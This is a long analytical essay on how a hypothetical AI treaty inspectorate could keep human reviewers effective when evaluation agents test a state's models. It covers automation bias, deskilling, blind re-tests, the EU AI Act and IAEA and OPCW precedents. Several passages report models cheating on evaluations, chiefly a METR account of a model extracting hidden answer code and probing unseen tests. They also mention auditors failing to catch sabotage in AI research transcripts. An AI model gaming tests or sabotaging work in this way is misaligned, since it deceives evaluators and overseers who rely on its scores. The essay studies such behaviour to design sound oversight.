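Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons and security laboratory, have studied this problem for nuclear inspectors. In *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues asked online volunteers to find a letter T among similar shapes on a cloudy background. The task needs no special knowledge but uses the same mental processes as searching a satellite image. Some volunteers saw boxes around supposed targets, and the researchers controlled how often the boxes were right.

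Without boxes, volunteers gave the right answer 79% of the time. Boxes improved their average even when only half of the simulated model's outputs were correct, and better models helped more. But the more accurate the model was, the less likely people were to notice its errors. They also answered faster, which suggests that they had stopped searching on their own.

Volunteers caught wrongly placed boxes more easily than missed targets. To check a box, a person only has to look inside it, while finding an unmarked target means searching the whole image. In the Sandia studies, people often failed to find more than half of the targets the model had missed. Volunteers with no aid found 72% of the targets, so the lack of a box probably led people to overlook targets they would otherwise have seen.

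Gastelum and colleagues recommend setting such software to produce more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses, but add that users may start to ignore a system that raises too many. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) also notes that false alarms often cause disuse, when people stop relying on a machine even where it is right. State A's reviewers would already be close to that point. After dismissing 20 wrong flags in a row, an inspector may dismiss the 21st, even though the model did copy the answer that time.

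### When expertise protects

In a second Sandia experiment, people looked for the curved cooling towers of power stations among windmills, smokestacks and other tall structures. Online volunteers did worse with wrong AI output than with none. A small group of Sandia's nuclear fuel specialists did not, and they still benefited when the output was right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors who examine tissue samples, also found that those who reported more experience relied less on the AI's suggestions. It warns that they may have ignored some good advice as well.

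Expertise often reduces the effect, and in two small groups it seems to have eliminated it. But it did not protect the experienced mammogram readers or the screening professionals in the eye-tracking study. One plausible explanation is that experts resist a wrong answer when they can check it at a glance. A specialist can recognize a cooling tower on sight, but assigning a mammogram to one of several categories of suspicion takes judgment, and the machine's suggestion can tip a doubtful case.

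Reading a run record is more like reading the mammogram. An inspector may have to work through hundreds of steps to find out whether a model solved a problem or came across the solution. The job is also new, so no inspector will have 20 years of practice at it. Gastelum and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear inspectors, who are experts in their field but may make decisions more like novices when they meet unfamiliar equipment. A reviewer who understands laboratory procedures could be an expert on one of the 100 tasks and a novice on the next if it concerns software.

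### Reading before the machine's verdict is shown

Research supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier research in which people who committed to an answer first relied on the AI less. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, reports that people, including doctors, deferred to the AI more when they saw its recommendation first.

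To apply this, the inspectorate would have to remove the flags and mix the flagged runs with unflagged successes. Hiding the agent's explanation would not be enough, because an inspector who receives a pile of 80 flagged runs knows the software flagged every one. The inspectorate would also have to give both kinds of run the same number of readers, or an inspector could tell that a run was flagged because it had a second reader. In State A, a second reader for the 150 sampled unflagged successes would add 75 hours to the 180 already planned.

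Inspectors would record a verdict and a reason before seeing the flag and the agent's account, and could then revise the verdict in writing. The inspectorate would learn how often they changed their verdicts and whether they were right to switch. Besides taking more time, this method may lead people to stick to a first impression and reject a correct flag. The West Point study suggests that this risk is real, since rejecting good advice was the more common mistake there.

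Time pressure could undo the benefit. In the tissue study, suggestions influenced doctors more when they had to hurry. If an inspectorate promised member states an answer within a week, its reviewers would probably end up guessing in their blind first readings.

### Planted errors

An inspectorate could mix runs with known answers into the reviewers' queue, some falsely flagged and others containing real cheating that wasn't flagged. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. The experiments above give this remedy only indirect support. Sandia's volunteers searched more carefully when the model erred more often, and Skitka's students made fewer errors when they thought the aid was unreliable, so regular errors should keep reviewers checking. None of the experiments tested whether planted errors keep reviewers alert over months of work.

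Planted runs are more clearly useful as a measurement. Whoever plants the cheats knows how many there are, so they can calculate what share an inspector caught. This isn't possible for State A's real runs, because nobody knows how many involved cheating. But if an inspector catches 16 of 20 planted cheats, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is about 56% to 94%, so the inspectorate would have to combine results from many inspections before it could compare one reviewer or method with another.

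The planted runs must look real, or inspectors will learn to recognise them. They must also stay out of State A's count. One official outside the review team could keep the list of planted runs, give State A's liaison officer a digital fingerprint of the list beforehand, and remove those runs before anyone calculates the rate.

### Two reviewers

A second inspector helps only if they make different mistakes from the first. Suppose each inspector accepts a wrong flag 40% of the time. If they err independently, both will accept the same wrong flag 16% of the time. If the flag misleads both in the same way, the figure could be as high as 40%, in which case the second inspector adds no protection.

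Skitka tested something close to this with 144 students, some flying alone and some in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped to watch the instruments and did multiplication problems. Pairs made as many errors of both kinds as students flying alone. But each pair shared a screen and an aid and could talk, so the experiment is evidence against joint review, but not against two separate readings.

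Hiding the software's flags may not be enough to keep reviewers independent. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to an AI system or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. The inspectors should therefore also wait to see each other's verdicts until both have written their own, and the head of the inspection should not give an opinion before then.

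One reader with a machine can do at least as well as two readers without one. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women, readers supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method of having two people read each scan. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez adds that cancers appearing between screening rounds, which readers may have missed, were no more common in the AI group. The trial is the strongest evidence for combining people and machines, but its software marked places on an image, which a radiologist can check quickly.

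### Training, prompts and accountability

Skitka's second experiment also compared instructions. The first group of students heard that they could check the aid's directions, the second heard that they must, and the third learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. The third group averaged 2.59 errors of commission out of six, compared with 3.84 in the first group. This improvement qualifies Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training cannot prevent the bias, but the training did not reduce errors of omission. Adding the word "Verify" to every message on the screen had no effect on either kind of error.

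The evidence on accountability is ambiguous. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional airline pilots in a simulator and made some of them accountable for their performance, which did not significantly change the results. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experimenters had imposed it, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The study doesn't establish whether feeling responsible made pilots more careful or careful pilots were more likely to feel responsible.

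The students in Skitka's study who thought the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges made more errors of both kinds. An inspectorate could at least avoid encouraging that belief, for instance by not describing its software as responsible for screening for cheating.

Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots, when describing how they had reached a decision, tended to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. An inspector's honest memory of checking a log is therefore weak evidence that they checked it. The review software should record which parts of the log the inspector opened, and in what order.

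### Confidence and reasons

The inspectorate could show its reviewers the software's confidence or its reasons for raising a flag. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, is the best evidence on showing confidence. All the doctors could consult diagnoses from a newer version of ChatGPT, and three of the six diagnoses contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light with a score averaged from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

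The trial tested the two signals together, so nobody can tell which one worked. The traffic light is itself a machine output. It helps when the three models spot the error, but if they all make the same mistake, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong answer. For State A, the inspectorate could take its rating from models made by developers in different countries and show it only after the inspectors have recorded a verdict.

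It is harder to assess whether reviewers should see the machine's reasons. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier findings that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is much easier than doing the task oneself. Sánchez is sceptical of explanations that a second program generates afterwards, because they need not reflect how the system reached its answer and may persuade even when false.

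Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either without help or with one of three kinds of output from the language model GPT-4. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without help. A bare diagnosis, or a list of five possible ones with short justifications, made no clear difference.

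Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped doctors identify the model's mistakes, but their figures on wrong diagnoses don't show that very clearly. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time when they saw step-by-step reasoning, between 25% and 31% of the time when they saw the diagnosis alone, and between 63% and 80% of the time when they saw the list. The gain from reasoning may therefore have come largely from radiologists accepting more of the correct answers. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and the gain from reasoning disappeared when the researchers looked only at cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong.

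An agent's explanation of a flag would be most useful if it showed the inspector where to look. A person can check a claim like "The model opened the file at step 14 and gave its answer at step 15" in a minute. A paragraph on why the behaviour is consistent with cheating is easier to believe than to test, and an inspector who reads several possible explanations from the agent may feel that the agent has already done the thinking.

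### Is the human check worth having?

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (November 2026), Shenoy, Zang and colleagues reported that people auditing AI research with AI assistance did little better than chance, and that the best AI auditors scored somewhat higher, with wide uncertainty.

In a trial that Sánchez describes, 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Results like this weaken the most common argument for human review, that people will catch what the machine gets wrong. Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impressions.

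This does not mean the inspectorate should replace its inspectors with a second AI system. A system that scores better on average may still miss the same errors as the agents it checks, especially if one company built both. *Trusting the Tool* also examines whether language models over-rely on the software tools they consult, as people do, so automation bias may not be limited to people. The inspectorate would have to compare agents alone, people alone and people working with agents on staged runs with known answers. If involving people made the results worse, it would need a reason other than accuracy to keep them, such as an accused state's claim to deal with somebody who can explain the decision.

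Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore do harm. In his view, they make it acceptable for governments to use faulty or controversial systems, because a person is supposedly there to catch the mistakes, and they let agencies and vendors shift the blame to that person.

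Green proposes instead that an agency should have to show, before it uses an algorithm, that the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public should then be able to review the agency's case and reject it. For an inspectorate, the member states would be the natural reviewers. They would see the results of the staged runs before they approved a mandate that relies on evaluation agents.

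One could reply that Green's evidence concerns the usual government arrangement, in which a busy official looks at a score. The traffic-light trial and the research on having people decide first suggest that a better arrangement can improve results. This answers his pessimism about people but doesn't undermine his proposal, since he wants agencies to produce trials of this kind.

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people have roles in an automated process besides correcting it, such as justifying a decision, protecting the dignity of those it affects or slowing the process down. On that view, an inspector who catches few errors may still be worth having, provided the rules say what the inspector's role is and nobody presents it as quality control.

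A defender of the inspectorate could also argue that the alternatives are worse. Green can tell a welfare agency to go on deciding cases without an algorithm. But if the member states reject the agents, they may have to choose between a few slow tests done by people and no verification at all. That is a fair reason to accept an imperfect check, but it doesn't justify overstating how good the check is.

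### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

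The evidence above suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Skitka's students still followed more than two wrong instructions out of six after hearing about the bias, and they missed as many unannounced events as before. The Pakistani doctors had already spent 20 hours learning about AI. A developer could comply with this part of the article by adding a warning to the manual, unless regulators ask for proof that overseers actually detect errors.

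The article is stricter about systems that use faces or other physical features to identify people at a distance. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. Two people checking a shared screen, as Skitka's crews did, would not meet this requirement. Evaluation agents that test a state's models are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so an inspectorate would have to adopt such a rule voluntarily.

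Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring and policing, and the later one covers AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Until the duties apply, an inspectorate that borrowed the article would have no enforcement decisions to show what counts as effective oversight.

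## Keeping inspectors able to test by hand

Blind readings and planted errors only help if an inspector can tell without help whether a model did a task. People learn to do this mostly by running tests themselves, but in State A's inspection the agents run all 1,000 tests.

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described the same difficulty in industrial plants where a computer controlled the process and a person stood by to take over. Skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost the skill to control the process by hand. Operators also take over only when the plant is behaving strangely, when the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought classroom teaching could not replace practice, because this kind of knowledge develops "only through use and feedback about its effectiveness".

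Many automated plants at the time had operators who had once run the process manually. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were relying on skills that nobody could expect later operators to have. An AI inspectorate would start in a similar position, because its first inspectors would probably come from companies and national institutes where they had tested models by hand, but people hired ten years later might only ever have supervised agents. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

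Her paper is a short argument based on older studies, and she did not measure any loss of skill herself. Researchers have since measured such losses in other professions.

### Losing a skill: doctors and pilots

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without such software at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, according to Sánchez. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

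All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so the study concerns the loss of a skill they already had. The researchers, quoted by The Hospitalist, had expected experience to protect them more against this loss. Detection rates fell more in centres that had started with higher rates, though some of that may be chance, since unusually high rates tend to drop back. The study did not assign examinations at random, and Sánchez notes that a change in the patients or the season could explain part of the result.

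These doctors still averaged 34 examinations each without AI in the three months after the software arrived, yet they found fewer growths. An inspectorate therefore can't assume that a quota of unaided work would preserve its inspectors' skills.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

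The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, but the margin of error in their trial would allow a fall of about five points for the experienced doctors. Those doctors also did no better with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. An inspector who tests a few runs by hand while agents do the rest would be in the Polish doctors' position.

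Pilots seem to keep some skills better than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. They could mostly still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigational step came next and recognising failed instruments. The experiment did not compare the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so it suggests a loss of skill but did not measure one. Testing a model requires a great deal of the kind of reasoning that gave the pilots trouble, and almost no manual control.

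### Never acquiring it: programmers

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to do two short tasks with a software library that was new to all of them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the research. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. The programmers who used it learned less about the new library, but they did not lose skills they already had.

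The gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked people to find and explain errors in code. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to solve them alone, which Shen and Tamkin believe explains their better scores. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Four programmers who had it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better learners may have preferred to ask questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so the trial did not measure how long the difference lasts.

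*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles whose results suggest the same thing. Participants solved puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Because participants chose whether to ask, the result doesn't prove that asking caused the weaker performance.

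An inspectorate could easily overlook the problem. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the data now available on AI use are far better at showing how people apply existing skills than whether they are gaining new ones. Similarly, an inspectorate's logs would record how many runs an inspector had reviewed, but not whether that inspector could have set one up.

### The testing skills at risk

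Task design is probably the skill least likely to be lost, because experts have to write new tasks before each visit to State A. They would stay in practice as long as they didn't let agents draft the tasks. But only a few people may write tasks, and the inspectors who travel to State A may never have written one.

Inspectors are more likely to lose the skill of drawing out a model's ability. Under State A's mandate, agents spend up to ten days trying instructions and tools on the practice tasks, and inspectors only approve the budget. An inspector who once did this well would lose practice, and their knowledge would go out of date, since a technique that worked on one model may not work on its successor. New staff might never learn the skill.

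Inspectors would get plenty of practice reading run records, with 80 flagged runs and a few hundred sampled ones per inspection, so new staff would learn the format quickly. But they might not learn what a normal run looks like, for example whether models often repeat a failed command three times before trying something else. People who have run many tests themselves pick this up without effort.

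Spotting a broken test environment is the skill new staff are least likely to acquire. Shen and Tamkin found the widest gap on debugging questions, which test a similar skill, and agents would take over most of the work that teaches it. The agent installs missing tools, and when a file doesn't exist, it reports the problem and an inspector approves the repair. In the international joint exercise of 2025, one puzzle failed because the test machine could not reach a file that opened normally in a browser. Someone who had never built a test machine might not think to check for that.

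### Ways to keep inspectors in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. An inspectorate could similarly require people to run a fixed share of every evaluation, from setting up the machine to scoring the result. This would give staff practice on the models they inspect, but it would take many hours and lengthen the visit. It would also expose more of State A's model to people who will remember what they saw.

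The inspectorate could get more out of those hours by using them for blind re-tests of the agents' work. An inspector would repeat tasks the agents had completed, without seeing the agents' results, and then compare those results with their own. The comparison would provide the feedback that Bainbridge thought essential and that the Polish doctors may have lacked when they missed a growth. An official outside the team could pick five tasks on which the model failed all ten of the agents' runs and five on which it succeeded every time. If an inspector gets the model to do a "failed" task, the agents may have given up too early or used a faulty set-up. If an inspector finds a shortcut in a "successful" one, the agents may have overlooked cheating. Re-testing both kinds avoids pushing State A's score in only one direction. The mandate should specify in advance what happens after a disagreement,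 such as repeating all ten runs of the task.

Inspectors could also spend six months in every four years testing models at a company or a national institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute. With 20 inspectors, two or three would be away at any time. An inspector who had worked for a company in State B would know its staff and some of its secrets, and State A might refuse to admit that person. Barring returning inspectors from working in certain countries would be awkward if only a few countries had advanced developers. The host might also use agents for most of its testing, so the agreement would have to guarantee that visiting inspectors could test by hand.

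Regular proficiency tests would show whether any of this was working. Inspectors could spend two days a year on exercises such as repairing a broken test machine or scoring a run without an agent's notes. For 20 inspectors that is 320 hours a year, plus the time to write new exercises. They should take the first test before the agents come into use, to give the inspectorate a baseline. If each inspector did 20 exercises, the 400 results would be enough to detect a fall in the average from 80% to 70%, though one inspector's drop from 16 correct answers to 14 could easily be chance.

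Someone would have to supervise these tests in person. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming site where nobody enforces a ban on AI, and linked them to the entry lists of supervised contests that ban it. The results are consistent with the idea that the contests' qualifying rounds admit people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead of practicing. The study is observational, but it supports judging inspectors by supervised tests rather than by the quality of their everyday reports.

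Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. That is a reason to hold proficiency tests separately from live inspections and to tell inspectors that the planted errors in their review queue were not made by the agents.

### The hours needed to hand-test 5% of runs

Five percent of State A's 1,000 runs is 50. Suppose inspectors take ten of the 100 tasks and run each five times, after the agents have finished. The hours below are assumptions, since no inspectorate has done this work:

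| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the tasks and checking the test machines | 10 tasks, 6 hours each | 60 |
| Running the model and scoring the result | 50 runs, 1 hour each | 50 |
| A second inspector checking each score | 50 runs, half an hour each | 25 |
| Total | | 135 |

Two inspectors would need a little under two weeks, on top of the 180 hours for reviewing flagged and sampled runs. The total depends heavily on the number of tasks, because each one takes six hours to prepare. Fifty tasks with one run each would take 375 hours, while five tasks with ten runs each would take 105 hours. If each run took three hours, the ten-task version would take 235 hours.

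With 20 such inspections a year, the ten-task version would take 2,700 hours, or 1.8 full-time posts of 1,500 hours each. Split among 20 inspectors, that is about three and a half weeks of hand testing each per year. Nobody has measured whether that is enough to maintain these skills.

Fifty runs are too few to confirm the agents' overall result. Even if inspectors chose the runs at random and got 56%, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, which covers everything from clear compliance to a clear breach. The inspectorate should therefore present the hand tests as practice and a search for faults, not as independent confirmation of the score.

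### When inspectors lose access

An inspectorate's knowledge also depends on access. Since Israel and the United States began attacking Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has kept IAEA inspectors out of the damaged ones. On 10 September 2026, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told Bloomberg that without inspections the Agency was losing "institutional memory" and continuity of knowledge about Iran's nuclear material, according to Infobae's *La OIEA dijo que Irán se niega a cooperar con las inspecciones* (2026). In November he said the Agency still could not say where Iran's roughly 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium were, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación para poder verificar si su programa* (2026).

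Grossi was talking about knowledge of one country's programme. His inspectors can keep up their technique in the many other states they visit. But if only a handful of states had AI models worth inspecting, one refusal could leave much of an AI inspectorate's staff without work to practise on. Their knowledge of State A's models would also go out of date as soon as State A replaced those models.

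Inspectors could keep practising on openly released models, which they can test without any government's permission. They could also write down what they have learned about State A's models before they forget it, such as which tasks caused trouble and how the models tended to cheat. State A may object to the inspectorate keeping such notes, so the mandate should specify what inspectors may keep if access ends.

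### If agents test better than people

If agents became much better than people at drawing out a model's abilities, an inspector who failed where an agent had succeeded would learn only that the agent was better at the job. The inspectorate would spend 135 hours per visit on a comparison whose result it already knew. Bainbridge described the same problem in industry, where companies installed computers because the computers did the job better than operators, then asked the operators to check them. She called this an "impossible task" and thought a person could at most judge whether the computer's decisions were acceptable overall.

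The best reason to keep inspectors able to test by hand is that someone has to be able to judge a challenge. Suppose State A complains that the scoring program for one task accepts wrong answers. An inspector can check this by opening the test machine, giving the scoring program a wrong answer and seeing whether it passes. The inspector doesn't need to be better than the agent at testing models to do this. If only the agents could do it, State A would have to accept the agents' word on a complaint about the agents. A second agent from another developer might help, but if the two disagreed, someone would still have to decide between them.

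This reply supports practice in building test machines, checking scoring programs and reading run records, but gives less reason to keep practising elicitation once agents are reliably better at it. The blind re-tests could help the inspectorate decide when to stop practising elicitation. If inspectors repeated 200 tasks that the agents had recorded as failures and never got the model to succeed, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that they would succeed on fewer than about 1.5% of such tasks. The inspectorate would need to repeat the check when models changed substantially.

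The reply also depends on a trained person being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. For some advanced tasks, that may stop being possible, however much inspectors practise. The inspectorate would then have to drop those tasks or rely on scores that none of its staff could defend. Bainbridge advised that if people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if that is less efficient. For the evaluation agents, this could mean fewer runs and fewer methods, which would make violations easier to miss.

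## Signing a finding

Once the reviewers have finished with State A's 80 flagged runs, one official has to sign off on the result and answer for it. The official has not watched the 1,000 runs and cannot check the thousands of small choices the agents made, so the signature should cover only what one person can find out before signing.

### What the official vouches for

An official who signs a finding should be able to vouch that the tests matched the mandate, that people reviewed the flags, that the finding states its uncertainty, and that the official was free to refuse to sign.

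The official compares the run record with the mandate's seven points and lists every departure. If the head of the inspection had six tasks repaired and 60 runs repeated, the finding should report both changes and give the scores from before and after the repair.

To check the review, the official could confirm that two inspectors recorded a verdict and a reason for each flagged run, then read ten of the 80 records picked at random. At half an hour each, that would take five hours. If the inspectors had misjudged one flag in five, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one mistake. If they had misjudged one in 20, the chance would be 40%. A sample with no mistakes is therefore evidence that the review did not go badly wrong, but a few errors could remain.

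The statement of uncertainty should include the margin of error, the success rate under each way of counting doubtful runs, and anything nobody tested, such as copies of the model on other servers.

The official's freedom to refuse to sign is harder to document. The inspectorate could withhold the draft from governments until the official signs, appoint the official for a fixed term that the Director cannot cut short, and record the changes the official requests.

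### Three estimates for one model

METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reported in June on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it was not supposed to see.

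METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks are reliable. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, so the interval for that estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work). The 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detected cheating, since every cheating attempt it missed counts as a success. METR also thinks the wording of its instructions may affect how often a model cheats.

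METR nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. This is reasonable when the main measurement fails, provided the evaluator names the other evidence, as METR did. But some of that evidence came from OpenAI, which had a stake in the conclusion. An inspectorate would have to verify State A's own scores before using them to clear State A.

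OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post, because METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement. METR writes that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information, and that METR changed no conclusions because of it. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. State A will also want to check a finding for secrets before other governments read it. The mandate could let State A ask for deletions but give it no power to approve or reject the conclusion. The official could note in the finding wherever a deletion has removed the reasons for a statement.

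### The score in State A's case

State A's result varies less than METR's, but the variation crosses the treaty's 50% line.

| Treatment of the 80 flagged runs | Successes | Runs counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review, all count as successes | 560 | 1,000 | 56% |
| Before review, all left out | 480 | 920 | 52.2% |
| Before review, all count as failures | 480 | 1,000 | 48% |
| After review, the 18 confirmed cheats count as failures | 542 | 1,000 | 54.2% |

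The mandate set the scoring rule before the tests began, so the official cannot choose which row of results to report. Under that rule, cheating that a reviewer has confirmed counts as failure, which gives a rate of 54.2%.

The official can be fairly confident that the model is above the 50% line. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 54.2% or more in about 0.4% of such tests. The software missed two cheated runs that the inspectors don't know about, and correcting for them would lower the rate to 54%. If the inspectors checked a sample of 150 unflagged successes and found no cheating, missed cheats would be unlikely to take the rate below 53.5%. Correcting for any faulty tasks among the 440 failures would be more likely to raise the rate than lower it.

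Now suppose the reviewers trusted the software and confirmed all 80 flags. Under the same rule, State A's model would score 48%. The inspectorate would then clear a state that had deployed a model above the limit without the required safeguards, even though the reviewers and the inspectorate had followed the mandate. Confirming 60 of the flags would be enough to cause the same mistake.

An official could notice this without reading any runs. The inspectorate would know from staged runs with known answers that its software wrongly flags about one in nine honest successes. At that rate, State A's results would include roughly 60 false flags, so a file in which reviewers confirmed all 80 flags should go to new reviewers.

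The official may also receive a file in which some runs remain unsettled. If reviewers confirmed 18 cheats and could not settle 41 other runs, the model would have at least 501 successes even if all 41 involved cheating, and the official could sign a finding of violation. With 42 unsettled runs, the count could be as low as 500, and the official could honestly sign only a statement that the inspectorate had reached no conclusion.

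### From "no indication" to non-compliance

IAEA staff use different phrases for what they can and cannot establish. Their strongest yearly conclusion, that all of a state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, rests on having found "no indication" of diversion or of undeclared material. Their conclusions are weaker for states that give them less access. In a June 2026 statement published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the EU described the additional protocols that grant wider access as indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared material.

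The staff can also stop drawing a conclusion, as they have for the states whose outdated protocol prevents inspections. In a 2025 report, the IAEA wrote, without accusing these states of anything, that it was "no longer able" to draw one for them, partly because so much time had passed since its Board decided in 2005 to replace the protocol.

UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog* reports a June 2025 statement to the Board on Iran in which Rafael Grossi expressed several levels of certainty. Grossi said the Agency could conclude that three undeclared locations had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the nuclear material from those locations was still outside its supervision. He said that unless Iran helped to resolve these issues, the Agency would "not be in a position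 to provide assurance" that the programme was exclusively peaceful. He did not say that Iran was building a weapon, and the evidence he described would not have supported that claim.

The Board had asked for an assessment of these issues by spring 2025, according to the resulting IAEA report. Later in the week of Grossi's statement, the Board declared Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. In November it resolved that Iran "must comply fully and without qualification", as Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reported. Grossi had described what his staff could verify, and the Board then decided what to demand of Iran.

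Non-compliance is a legal judgment, which the Agency's statute leaves to the Board. This division of roles helps inspectors, who will need the state's cooperation again after the vote. But governments may vote according to their alliances and decline to find a breach that the evidence supports. The statement of facts should therefore be clear enough for outsiders to notice when that happens.

A numerical limit leaves the member states less to decide. If the official signs a statement that a model succeeded in 54.2% of runs and that State A deployed it without the extra safeguards, any reader can compare that figure with the 50% limit. The member states would still have to judge whether some partial safeguard satisfied the treaty, and how much it matters if State A has since withdrawn the model. The official should sign the facts and leave the declaration of non-compliance to the member states.

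### When inspectors disagree: Douma

On 7 April 2018 dozens of people died in Douma, near Damascus. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies compliance with the treaty banning such weapons, sent a fact-finding mission. In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Two OPCW inspectors objected, and the public learned of their objections mainly through leaks.

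Ian Henderson had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. He thought it more likely that somebody had placed both by hand than that an aircraft had dropped them, which would suggest that rebels had staged the attack. The official report omitted his assessment, according to SABC News. Brendan Whelan, who had written most of the first draft, complained to the Director-General, Fernando Arias, that the final report left out the opinion of German toxicologists. Whelan (2026) writes that they had ruled out chlorine as the cause of more than 40 deaths. He believes that including their opinion and some omitted sample data would have reversed the report's conclusion.

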